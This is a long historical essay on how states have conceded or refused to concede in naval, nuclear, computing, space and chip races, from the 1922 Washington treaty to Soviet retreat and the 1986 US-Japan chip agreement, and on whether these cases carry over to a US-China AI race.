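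President Warren Harding invited the naval powers to Washington in November 1921. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes his plan to talk sweetly at first and, if the others refused to agree, to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!" Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened the conference by naming the ships that each of the main navies, including his own, should scrap. The treaty, which Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) prints in full, set these limits:

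| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

Japan had wanted 70% of American strength rather than 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed, but Japanese planners considered it decisive. They assumed a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would need to be about 50% larger than theirs. At a 70% ratio the American fleet would be 43% larger, and at 60% it would be 67% larger.

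Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60% in return for limits on Pacific bases. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones on most of their Pacific islands. The agreement covered the Philippines, Guam and British Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore, where Britain later built a major base. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that this made it hard for the United States or Britain to project naval power into the region early in a war with Japan. Hughes agreed partly because he did not expect Congress to pay for such bases. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap, and in exchange the Americans finished two more ships and the British built two.

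The limit on bases was worth more to Japan than a promise of peace. Without a strong base west of Hawaii, an American fleet would have had to fight nearly 4,000 miles from its repair yards, whatever the American government intended. If the Americans broke the agreement, they would need years to build docks and fortifications, and Japan would probably notice. This made the commitment problem much smaller than it had been for Germany, which had asked Britain for a pledge of neutrality that Britain could have broken in a day.

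Japan also lost its alliance with Britain, which dated from 1902. The pact that replaced it committed Britain, Japan, the United States and France only to consult one another. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents* attributes Katō's acceptance to the cost of a race and the wish to cooperate with the United States.

### Reading Japan's telegrams

Hughes had another advantage, because a small American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. On 28 November 1921 Tokyo told Katō that he could accept 5:5:3 if pressed. Yardley's staff decoded the message on 2 December, Hughes held firm, and Japan agreed about a week later. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a US National Security Agency (NSA) history, quotes Yardley as saying that poker is fairly easy once you have seen the other player's hidden card. The history begins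 by warning that it "may be only 80 percent true".

The codebreakers probably improved the American terms rather than making the treaty possible. The NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls their work "of mixed importance", since some translations arrived after the papers had printed the news, but concludes that it helped to hold Japan to the minimum it would accept. Hughes also had public hints that Japan might settle. In a November State Department telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he cites a press statement in which Katō apparently asked for a ratio only "slightly greater than 60 percent".

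Yardley had removed one of Fearon's causes of failed bargains, private information about what the other side would accept. But the resulting deal was barely tolerable to Japan. In 1931 Yardley published the story in a best-selling book, which probably did not help the Japanese officials who had defended the treaty.

### Keeping count of battleships

The treaty had no inspectors. It relied on battleships being enormous, taking about three years to build and needing a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could watch. Each country had to tell the others when it started and finished a new capital ship, and how large the ship was. The treaty defined a ship's weight as fully equipped and crewed but without fuel, so that every country measured tons the same way. It also capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and banned nearly all new ones for ten years.

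The rules for scrapping were just as specific. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, each navy had to make its surplus ships useless for war by removing the guns, ammunition and other equipment. Within 18 months it had to sink them or break them up, except for one ship that it could convert into a target.

A secret breach would have shifted the naval balance slowly. Two extra battleships of 35,000 tons each would have brought Japan to 73% of American strength, but they would have taken years to build, and the Americans could have started ships of their own in that time. Powell's model of war predicts that bargains survive this kind of gradual shift. Negotiators could also argue over a simple number, the ratio between the fleets, and nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent measure for AI capability.

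The ability to count ships did not always prevent suspicion. In 1909 Britain panicked that Germany was building ships faster than German law allowed, but it was not. In 1914 Churchill wanted to propose mutual inspections to reduce the spying and ill feeling on both sides, but the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, stopped him from going to Germany to discuss it. Navies also competed in whatever the Washington Naval Treaty left out. It set no limit on the number of cruisers below 10,000 tons, so the powers raced to build those instead.

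### Britain accepts equality with the United States

In 1889 Britain adopted the rule that its navy should match the next two largest combined. At Washington it settled for equality with the United States. *Washington Naval Conference (1921-22)* quotes the historian Nathan Miller, who called this "both a truly historic step and a recognition of existing reality". Britain owed the United States more than $4 billion from the First World War and could not afford to race against an economy more than twice the size of its own.

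Britain agreed to naval equality with the United States while its own fleet was still larger. In 1922 it kept 580,450 tons of capital ships and the Americans kept 500,650, though many of the British ships were older and the two fleets would become equal only as Britain replaced them. In return, the Americans abandoned a building programme that would have taken their fleet past the Royal Navy. According to *War Clouds Disappear*, a newspaper report from that December, Churchill told an audience in London that the American proposal had ended the great danger of naval competition between the two countries.

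Naval parity with the United States was one step in a British retreat that had begun in the 1890s. In 1896 Britain accepted American demands for arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. In 1901 it agreed that the United States could build and control a canal across Central America on its own, and soon afterwards withdrew most of its warships from the region. In 1940 it gave the United States long leases on bases in the Americas, partly in return for 50 old destroyers. American pressure on the pound helped to force Britain out of Suez in 1956, which ended any doubt that the United States led.

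Britain and the United States never fought over this, largely for strategic reasons. The early American demands concerned the western hemisphere, where Britain could give way without endangering its own islands. Germany was building a fleet a few hundred miles from the English coast, so Britain needed its ships at home. Britain would also have struggled to defend Canada against an American invasion. Each concession was small, and none gave the United States the means to conquer Britain.

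Other explanations stress a common language, close family and business ties, and the spread of democracy in Britain. These probably made British leaders more willing to believe that American power would not threaten them. But the two countries also shared a language when they fought in 1812 and nearly fought again in 1861. Even after 1922, American officers kept a plan for war with the British Empire, and talks on cruisers collapsed in 1927 because the two countries could not agree. How much trust Britain would have needed to concede without a common enemy remains disputed.

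It is also debatable how far Britain chose to hand over its position. Many British leaders saw parity as a way to protect the empire by avoiding a race they would lose, not as a retirement from world leadership. The transfer was peaceful between Britain and the United States, but it happened during the two world wars, the most destructive wars in history. Those wars caused much of it by exhausting Britain's wealth.

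### Why Japan left

The Washington treaty divided the Japanese navy. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, uses Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition, especially on the naval general staff, to the ministry leaders who supported arms limits. The dispute reached a crisis over cruisers at the London conference of 1930. Japan again asked for 70% of American strength and again accepted 60%, this time in heavy cruisers, although it got about 70% across all the smaller warships combined. The head of the naval staff, Katō Hiroharu (no relation to the earlier negotiator), tried to take his objections to the emperor, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. That November a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had approved the London treaty, and Hamaguchi died the following year.

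Concession then became politically harder in Japan. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and Japan announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations. *Return to great power competition* describes a long public relations campaign by the navy. The navy first let friendly journalists argue for and against the treaties, then lost control of the debate after 1930 and began to make its own case in 1933. According to *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton 2017), the navy demanded a drastic revision of the Washington system in 1934, and the government took up its demands.

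On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the treaty. In its note, Japan called for "the discontinuance of the ratio system" and denied any wish for "naval aggrandisement" (Saito, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Its navy was already designing battleships almost twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. US Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty (Hull (1934), *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*).

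Status was part of the problem, because the written ratio was a yearly reminder to the Japanese public that their country ranked below two others. But the ratio had also restrained the Americans, and the first of Japan's giant battleships, the *Yamato*, did not enter service until seven years after Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. By then Congress had voted to expand the American fleet by about 70%. In December 1941 Japan's navy was about 70% as large as the American one, the proportion it had asked for in 1921, and its planners expected this to fall to about 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Prasad and Welch quote the historian Nick Mulder's view that Japanese leaders saw their opportunity shrinking in late 1941 and attacked before their position got worse.

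## Economic defeat: the Soviet Union and Japan's chip industry

In the 1980s the Soviet Union also saw its position weakening, but unlike Japan in 1941 it made concessions. Between 1987 and 1990 it signed a lopsided missile treaty, cut its army without asking for anything in return, did not intervene when Eastern Europe overthrew its communist rulers, and let a united Germany join NATO. No other nuclear power has conceded so much without a war. The Soviet Union was losing an economic competition, much like the follower in Sytsma's model. It was not facing military defeat, since it had more nuclear warheads than the United States.

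Japan also gave way under economic pressure in the 1980s, over memory chips, but to an ally and at a much lower price.

### The cost of keeping up

Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, date the sharpest slowdown to the mid-1970s, and growth halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster. Britain had lagged Germany by only 0.8 points a year in the 20 years before 1913, and British politicians were alarmed. The Soviet economy was also much smaller to begin with. Relative to the American economy, it peaked at 57% in 1970, according to a CIA estimate that many economists consider too generous.

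In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union spent about 40% of its budget and 15% to 20% of its GDP on defence, at least four times the American share. Its allies were expensive too. Moscow sent Eastern Europe energy and raw materials in exchange for goods that were often too shoddy to sell elsewhere.

The technology gap worried the generals most. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made 8.7 million. Soviet officers thought their current weapons were competitive but feared the next generation of American ones, which would rely on microelectronics. General Makhmut Gareev, a deputy chief of the general staff, later described a plan for a crash programme in electronics on the scale of the Soviet nuclear effort. The country had managed such a leap in the 1950s, when its economy was growing fast. By the 1980s, according to Gorbachev's memoirs, the military was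 already taking 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles spent on science, so there was little left to redirect.

Copying had also become less useful. Western companies were sharing the cost of new technology with foreign partners, and one study found that new alliances in information technology and biotechnology rose from about seven a year in the early 1970s to 271 in the mid-1980s. Soviet industry's own isolation and Western export controls cut it off from such alliances. Soviet spies could still steal designs, but Brooks and Wohlforth cite former KGB officer Vladimir Putin's recollection that the spies grew frustrated because industry at home could not use what they sent back.

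American pressure added to these problems but did not create them. The slowdown began two decades before President Reagan's military build-up, and most of its causes lay in the Soviet system.

### From the missile treaty to German unification

At first, Gorbachev planned to raise military spending between 1986 and 1990, escalated the war in Afghanistan and agreed to send more arms to allies in the developing world. He expected faster growth to pay for this. Growth did not pick up, and in 1986 the price of oil, the main Soviet export, roughly halved. The table lists each year's main concession beside the economic figures collected by Brooks and Wohlforth.

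| Year | Growth | Budget deficit (% of GDP) | Internal debt (% of GDP) | Main concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.1% | 2.4 | 20 | None |
| 1987 | 1.3% | 6.2 | 22 | Treaty banning intermediate-range missiles |
| 1988 | 2.1% | 8.8 | 36 | Unilateral troop cuts |
| 1989 | 1.5% | 11 | 43 | Acceptance of revolutions in Eastern Europe |
| 1990 | −12% | 14 | 55 | Acceptance of a united Germany in NATO |
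| 1991 | −13% | 20 | No figure | End of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance |

Soviet output collapsed only after Moscow had given up control of Eastern Europe, so the collapse cannot explain that decision. But deficits and debt had already been rising for years.

The treaty of December 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side also let the other's inspectors visit its bases and monitor one of its missile factories from outside. Moscow had refused foreign inspectors for four decades, and this was its first real step toward inspected limits on its nuclear forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, told the American secretary of state that the Soviet Union was in trouble and "that is why we made such a lopsided deal". According to History News Network's *Records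 show Gorbachev was willing to go much further*, Gorbachev would have accepted deeper cuts than the Americans expected or could match.

A year later, in a speech to the United Nations, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 troops within two years. He offered this unilaterally, outside the arms talks then under way (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. Address*, 1988). About 50,000 of the troops and 5,000 tanks would leave Eastern Europe (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The cut was about a tenth of a force of 5.1 million, and the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* noted that Moscow would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States.

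The West was slow to respond. President-elect George H. W. Bush asked for time to review the issues, and the National Security Archive (2008) argues that this wasted at least a year of possible arms cuts. Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* adds that some of Bush's officials suspected a scheme to divide NATO. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), Italian officials worried that the public would stop supporting defence spending if it felt less threatened. A trailing state that concedes without a deal may therefore have to wait for its reward, because the leading state suspects a trick or has come to rely on having an enemy.

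In the same speech Gorbachev said that every country had the right to choose its own system. *Mikhail Gorbachev* (Brown, 2021) reports that when a colleague warned him early in 1989 that this would cause a crisis in Eastern Europe, he replied that "they will have to decide for themselves how they will live". By the end of the year the communist governments of Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania had fallen or were giving up power. Moscow had not planned this. *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) argues that Gorbachev would happily have kept the region if its citizens had not organised against their rulers. But he had become willing to sacrifice less to keep it.

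Germany was harder for Moscow to give up, because of the huge Soviet losses in the war and the more than 300,000 Soviet troops still stationed in the east. Gorbachev at first opposed NATO membership for a united Germany, then accepted it in July 1990. West Germany guaranteed a loan of 5 billion marks and later added about 15 billion marks in grants and credit, much of it to house the returning soldiers. In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, had suggested to Gorbachev that NATO would not move east. The settlement signed that September kept foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany but did not mention countries further east, and three of Moscow's former allies joined NATO in 1999. Whether Baker's words amounted to a promise is still disputed, so a conceding state has good reason to get its guarantees in writing.

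### Economic decline or new ideas?

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that economic decline made retreat the most likely Soviet choice. They think the Soviet Union was more sensitive to decline than earlier great powers because it had a single main rival, which gained whatever the Soviets lost. It was also a challenger, and a challenger that stops gaining has to rethink its approach, while a leading state can decline for a long time and still be first.

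Their best evidence comes from hard-liners. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, yet he later said the country had "simply lacked the power" to oppose the United States and its allies. Igor Belousov, who ran the Military-Industrial Commission, told colleagues that, given the state of the economy, they could accept a two-to-one disadvantage in strategic arms, or worse. Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for the defence industry, disagreed. He claimed defence took less than 12% of output, but later said it might have been 15%.

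Robert English explains Gorbachev's foreign policy mainly through ideas. *Russia and the Idea of the West* (English, 2000) traces the policy to a generation of liberal academics and officials, and to an intellectual revolution that began well before Gorbachev took power. The Hoover Institution's *Gorbachev's Foreign Policy* lists the principles of this "new thinking", which included the beliefs that nuclear weapons threatened all of humanity and that the arms race had to stop. *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (English, 2002) accepts that economic decline was necessary for the reforms but denies that it was sufficient, since most Soviet leaders would have been content to get by without them.

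The historian Archie Brown puts more weight on Gorbachev himself. In Rorotoko's *The Human Factor* (2021), he says the slowdown was only one of the things that prompted Gorbachev to reform. He adds that no other member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, would have chosen democracy at home or told Eastern Europeans they could choose their own system.

The timing gives some support to English and Brown. Transcripts show that the Politburo was already very worried about the country's relative power in 1980, but the large concessions came seven to ten years later, under a different leader. Trachtenberg (2014) counters in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that the retreat began earlier than people think. In December 1981 the Polish government was struggling to contain Solidarity, an independent trade union with millions of members. Yuri Andropov, then head of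 the KGB, told the Politburo that Soviet troops would not go in "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity", partly because Western sanctions would hurt the Soviet economy. No colleague objected. This is striking evidence, but the Polish army imposed martial law three days later, so the Politburo never had to stand by that decision.

English's case would also be stronger if the hard-liners had worked out another strategy. English cites an interview with General Gareev, who wanted to abandon costly allies in the developing world and stop matching American weapons one for one. Brooks and Wohlforth went back to the interview and found that Gareev had also wanted to shrink the armed forces, reduce the Soviet presence in Eastern Europe and stop building aircraft carriers, which would have been a bigger retreat than anything Gorbachev did before 1988. On whether to scale back, then,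 the evidence favours the economic explanation.

Gorbachev's statements about his motives are less helpful. In October 1986 he told the Politburo that the country would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". In a retrospective, *Perestroika and New Thinking*, he stresses that ordinary people begged him to prevent a war. Earlier statements are usually safer evidence than later ones, but English and his critics agree that economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument for persuading sceptics, so he had a reason to stress it whatever he believed.

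Other communist states suggest that economic decline only partly explains the Soviet retreat. China also needed Western technology in 1989, and its leaders opened the economy but sent the army against protesters in Beijing. North Korea suffered a much worse economic collapse in the 1990s, including a famine, and kept working on a nuclear bomb. The Soviet plotters of 1991 had accepted military cuts but tried to take power when the country itself was about to become a weaker union. Moscow probably pulled back because of economic decline, but Gorbachev's convictions explain how far it went without shooting.

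Nuclear weapons made the Soviet retreat safer. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that neither power politics nor liberal ideas can explain the outcome unless nuclear weapons are central to the explanation. Brooks and Wohlforth give them a smaller role, as a margin of safety that made retreat easier to accept. That fits the earlier invented example, in which a secure deterrent made conceding and continuing to race almost equal in value. Once racing became ruinously expensive, conceding became the better option.

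The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that top Soviet generals, notably Akhromeev, had opposed the 1988 troop cuts, although Yazov recalled that the military had supplied the data for the cuts and thought them reasonable. Akhromeev retired on the day of the speech, officially because of his health.

### Copying IBM

Two decades earlier, the Soviet Union had given up on leading in ordinary computing. Its engineers could build good machines, such as the BESM-6 of the late 1960s, which performed about a million operations a second. But the country made many incompatible models and had little software for any of them. In 1964 IBM had announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to build its own version with its Eastern European allies, so that users could run the large amount of software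 already written for IBM machines.

Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, objected that copying IBM would keep Soviet computers behind for good. The first copies went into production in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM delivered the originals, and by then IBM was selling the next generation. Making the design work with worse Soviet components took much of the effort that copying was supposed to save. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the decision to copy the greatest American victory of the Cold War.

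That is an exaggeration, because the copies gave Soviet factories and ministries a standard machine for the first time, and an original design would have suffered from the same poor chips and the same planning system. The armed forces also kept a separate line of Soviet-designed computers, the Elbrus, for missile defence. The Soviet government therefore settled for following at a distance only in the part of computing where it thought being second was acceptable.

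The Soviet Union could copy IBM's design without trusting the United States or announcing the decision. That choice was still hard to reverse, because each year the country trained more engineers on the design and wrote more programs that ran on nothing else. When personal computers arrived, Soviet industry copied those too.

### Leaving the race to the Moon

In August 1964, the Soviet leadership approved a plan to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, three years after President Kennedy had set the same goal for the United States. The programme had less money than Apollo, and its chief designers feuded. Its rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage, and engineers never fired the whole stage on the ground before launching it. All four launches failed between February 1969 and November 1972. The second destroyed its launch pad 17 days before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon.

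The government halted work on the N1 in 1974 and formally cancelled it two years later. It never admitted that it had been racing. Officials said that robots were a cheaper and safer way to explore the Moon, which was believable because Soviet probes had brought back lunar soil and a Soviet rover had driven across the surface. Cosmonauts went to space stations instead and set endurance records there. The Soviet press did not tell the full story until 1989.

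The Soviet Union left the Moon race unilaterally, without making promises or accepting inspectors. Leaving was easy because the prize was mostly prestige, and the United States had already won that with Apollo 11. In Prasad and Welch's terms, this was a definite race, and it was over. Secrecy helped, because a government that has never announced a goal can drop it without humiliation. The Soviet Union gave up a contest it could do without, while continuing to expand its missile forces in the one it thought its survival depended on.

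The Soviet exit from the Moon race was less complete than it looked. Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed the N1 rocket's engines, was ordered to destroy them but kept dozens in storage, and an American company bought some in the 1990s. If nobody inspects a state that leaves a race, it can keep much of what it would need to return.

### The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement

Japan's 1986 concession concerned DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. American companies dominated this market in the 1970s. From 1976 to 1980 the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme, and the companies then built large factories whose chips had fewer defects than American ones. By 1986 they had nearly 80% of the world market. Prices had crashed in 1985, and Intel, which made the first commercially successful DRAM, had stopped making it.

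American producers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, meaning selling below cost, and complained that foreign companies had less than a tenth of the Japanese chip market. With Washington preparing heavy duties, the two governments reached a five-year agreement in July 1986. It had three main parts:

- Japanese companies would give their cost data to the US Commerce Department, which would set a minimum price for each company's exports to the United States.
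- The Japanese government would monitor the prices of chips sold to other countries.
- Japan would help foreign companies sell more chips there. A confidential side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that their share would pass 20% within five years.

The American government believed Japan had promised foreign companies 20% of its chip market, but the Japanese government said it had only acknowledged the American industry's expectation. In April 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was violating the agreement and imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. He lifted some of the tariffs that year as dumping declined. The rest lasted until 1991, when the two governments openly included the 20% target in a new agreement. Foreign companies reached it in the last quarter of 1992.

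Japan had accepted limits with a form of inspection, but they covered prices and market access rather than technology. It kept its factories, engineers and research. The United States also protected Japan under the security treaty and bought more than a third of its exports, and a trade war would have put both at risk. China faces American chip controls but has no such protection. Tokyo also had no reason to fear that the United States would use better memory chips against it, so the commitment problem hardly arose.

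A 1987 scandal showed how closely trade and security were linked. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had illegally sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Japanese government quickly tightened its export laws.

### Why Japan's memory chips declined

Japanese companies had about half of the world market for all semiconductors in 1988 and about a tenth by 2019. Their decline in memory chips was even steeper. South Korea overtook Japan in DRAM in the late 1990s, and Elpida, the last large Japanese producer, went bankrupt in 2012 and became part of the American company Micron.

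The timing of Japan's decline does not fit very well with the agreement as its cause. Japan's overall share was still rising two years after the agreement began, and much of the fall came after the arrangement expired in 1996. The price floors even helped Japanese companies at first. Memory was scarce and expensive in 1988, so they made large profits at the expense of American computer makers.

Those high prices also helped Samsung, a South Korean company that had entered the business in 1983 with technology licensed from Micron and had been losing money. Samsung kept building factories when demand was weak and Japanese companies were holding back, and by the early 1990s it was the largest DRAM maker in the world. So the agreement probably hurt Japan most by helping Samsung, which it did not cover.

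The yen's rise did more immediate damage. A dollar bought about 240 yen in September 1985, when the main industrial countries agreed to push the dollar down, and about 120 by the end of 1987. That doubled Japanese costs in dollars. The US government had also wanted a stronger yen, so American pressure as a whole mattered more than the chip agreement.

Japanese companies also made poor decisions. They had learned to make highly reliable memory for mainframe computers and were slow to switch to the cheaper chips that personal computers needed. Most were divisions of large conglomerates, which hesitated to invest during Japan's long slump in the 1990s. They also missed the shift towards companies that design chips and leave the manufacturing to specialists such as TSMC in Taiwan.

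Nobody can put exact percentages on these causes, but Korean competition and company strategy best explain why the decline lasted so long, because both continued after the agreement had ended and the yen had fallen from its peak. The agreement opened the Japanese market but did not bring most American memory makers back. If a leader uses economic pressure to weaken a rival, a third country may take the rival's place.

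### How long the concessions took, and which lasted

Economic pressure worked much faster on Japan than on the Soviet Union. American chipmakers filed their main complaint in June 1985 and had an agreement 13 months later, although reaching the 20% target took another six years. The Soviet Union signed the missile treaty more than a decade after its economy worsened sharply, and it first spent several years trying to revive growth. An American strategist who predicted in 1975 that Soviet decline would bring concessions would have been right, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and a new missile race began in Europe before it made any.

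The arms limits were easy to reverse. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. In 2007 Russia stopped carrying out a 1990 treaty limiting tanks and other conventional forces in Europe, and it formally left in 2023. But Moscow never rebuilt the army it had in 1988, and its nuclear arsenal is still a small fraction of the Soviet one.

Russia went on accepting the independence of only some of its neighbours. It invaded Georgia in 2008, and later seized Crimea and launched a full invasion of Ukraine. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2022) calls the end of the Cold War "a mirage" and argues that Russian rulers never stopped trying to be the West's equal, even though the gap widened radically after 1991. On that view, the Soviet Union had run out of money for the competition but still wanted to compete.

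Moscow's territorial concessions have held where another power was ready to defend them after Russia's leaders changed their minds. Russia has not tried to retake Poland or eastern Germany. Both are in NATO, so an attack on either would mean war with the United States. Ukraine and Georgia, which Russia invaded, had no such protection.

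## Whether the historical cases carry over to AI

Gorbachev can be cited as a precedent for China conceding an AI race, and Stalin as a precedent for it refusing. Both led the Soviet Union against the United States, so a general resemblance to the Cold War does not show which of them a trailing state would follow.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studies how governments misuse comparisons like these. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) describes a note President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself while deciding whether to send large forces to Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he went on to take much more. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly warned Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich. Nobody knew what would happen if the United States stayed out of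 Vietnam, but the well-known aftermath of Munich made the outcome seem predictable.

Historical analogies for the AI race can also assume the outcome they are meant to predict. Calling the race a new Cold War suggests that the side with the weaker economy will eventually give up, while calling it a new Manhattan Project suggests that the rival will catch up in four years.

No comparison will match in every respect. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer, who called a perfect analogy "a contradiction in terms". What matters is whether the differences affect the outcome, which a reader can test in four steps:

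1. Name the step of concession that the losing state reached.
2. List the conditions that led it to go that far.
3. Check whether each condition holds between the United States and China in AI.
4. Look for a case with similar conditions and a different outcome.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) likens the AI race to the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and argues for a new détente based on AI arms control. The ceilings on missile launchers that followed in 1972 were a formal cap. By then the Soviet Union had caught up, the Cuban crisis had frightened both governments, and each side could check the limits by satellite. None of these conditions yet holds for China and AI. Ferguson's comparison is a good argument that two rivals can both benefit from limits, but a poor guide to whether the weaker one would accept them while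 it was still behind, as the Soviet Union was when it refused them in 1946.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the main cases from the last four sections. Some entries are judgements, especially those about a state's chance of catching up or rebuilding what it gave up.

| Case and step reached | Occupation | Nuclear arms on the losing side | Security guarantee | Shared outside threat | Verifiability | Chance to catch up later | How long it lasted |
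|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1913: following at a distance | No | Did not exist | No | No | High | Low | Until war in 1914 |
| Germany, 1919: inspected limits | Partial | Did not exist | Western border only, from 1925 | No | Low | High | 16 years on paper |
| Britain, 1922: formal cap | No | Did not exist | No | Germany, before 1918 | High | Low | Britain never regained its lead |
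| Japan, 1922: formal cap | No | Did not exist | No, but limits on bases | No | High | Low | 14 years |
| Soviet Union, 1946: refused | No | None | No | No | Disputed | High | No concession |
| China, 1955–64: refused | No | None | Soviet alliance, until it broke down | No | No inspections | Fair | No concession |
| West Germany, 1954: inspected limits | Until 1955 | None | American | Soviet Union | High | High in civilian industry | Nuclear limits still hold |
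| Japan, 1967: formal cap, later inspected | Until 1952 | None | American | Soviet Union and China | High | High | Still holds |
| Soviet computing, about 1970: following at a distance | No | Yes | No | No | Low | Low | Until the Soviet Union ended |
| Soviet Moon programme, 1974: leaving the frontier | No | Yes | No | No | Low | Fair | Moscow never returned to the race |
| Japanese memory chips, 1986: limits on prices | Until 1952 | None | American | Soviet Union | Fair | Already ahead | 10 years |
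| Soviet Union, 1987: inspected limits on some missiles | No | Yes | No | No | High | Low | Until 2019 |
| South Africa, 1991: inspected disarmament | No | Yes | No | No | High | Fair | Still holds |
| Iraq, 1991: inspected limits | Only from 2003 | None | No | No | Disputed | Fair | Until the invasion of 2003 |
| Ukraine, 1994: inspected disarmament | No | Yes, without launch codes | Assurances only | No | High | Low | Still holds, despite invasion |
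| Libya, 2003: inspected disarmament | No | None | No | Little | High | Low | Until the government fell in 2011 |
| Iran, 2015: inspected limits | No | None | No | Little | High | High | Four years |

West Germany and Japan have kept their nuclear limits for more than half a century under American protection. Iraq, Iran and the Germany of 1919 accepted inspected limits from hostile powers without such protection, and none of those arrangements lasted more than 16 years. The Soviet missile treaty of 1987 lasted longer. It is the only case in the table in which an undefeated great power accepted limits on its nuclear weapons and let its main rival carry out inspections, which makes it the closest match for China. But it covered only one class of missile, and the Soviet Union kept thousands of other warheads.

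Most of the conditions behind the lasting concessions are missing between the United States and China. Neither can occupy the other. The United States can't protect China as it protected West Germany, because it is the power China has most reason to fear. No third country threatens both of them enough to bring them together. Inspectors could count chips but would struggle to tell what they were used for. China's nuclear weapons make both conceding and racing safer. Beijing also has little reason yet to think the American lead is too durable to overcome. Following at a distance, as the Soviet Union did in computing, fits these conditions best because it requires neither trust nor inspectors.

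The table has its own selection problem, because it consists of famous cases and leaves out governments that never tried to compete. West Germany and post-war Japan had both an occupation and American protection, so comparing them with the other cases cannot show which mattered more.

### Allison's count of wars

The best-known larger sample is Graham Allison's, which Belfield cited. Allison uses "Thucydides's Trap" to name the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, after the Greek historian who thought Sparta's fear of a rising Athens had made war inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Allison's project at Harvard, lists 16 such rivalries since the late 15th century, 12 of which ended in war. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that the team took its cases from standard histories, tried to find every such rivalry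 rather than a representative sample, and defined a war as a conflict that killed at least 1,000 people a year.

Critics dispute Allison's selection of cases. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects that Allison never says how large or fast a shift in power has to be to count. RSIS (2019), a Singapore research institute, points out that the list includes Sweden's challenge to the Hapsburgs but not Prussia's challenge to Austria. Prussia and Austria went to war in 1866, so leaving them out lowers the share of cases that ended in war. Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) questions one of the four peaceful cases, Germany's rise past Britain and France, because the United States was protecting all three.

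Such choices change the result substantially. Allison's project was considering 14 more cases, seven of which ended in war. Hanania calculates that including them would give 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63% instead of 75%. Among cases since the mid-20th century, one in seven ended in war. Hanania also notes that Allison leaves out other variables, most obviously nuclear weapons, which may explain why the recent cases were more peaceful.

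Hanania's other main objection is that Allison counted only states that were already antagonists, so his cases are a poor guide to how any two powerful states would behave. This is a good objection to a general theory of rising powers, but it matters less here because the United States and China are already rivals.

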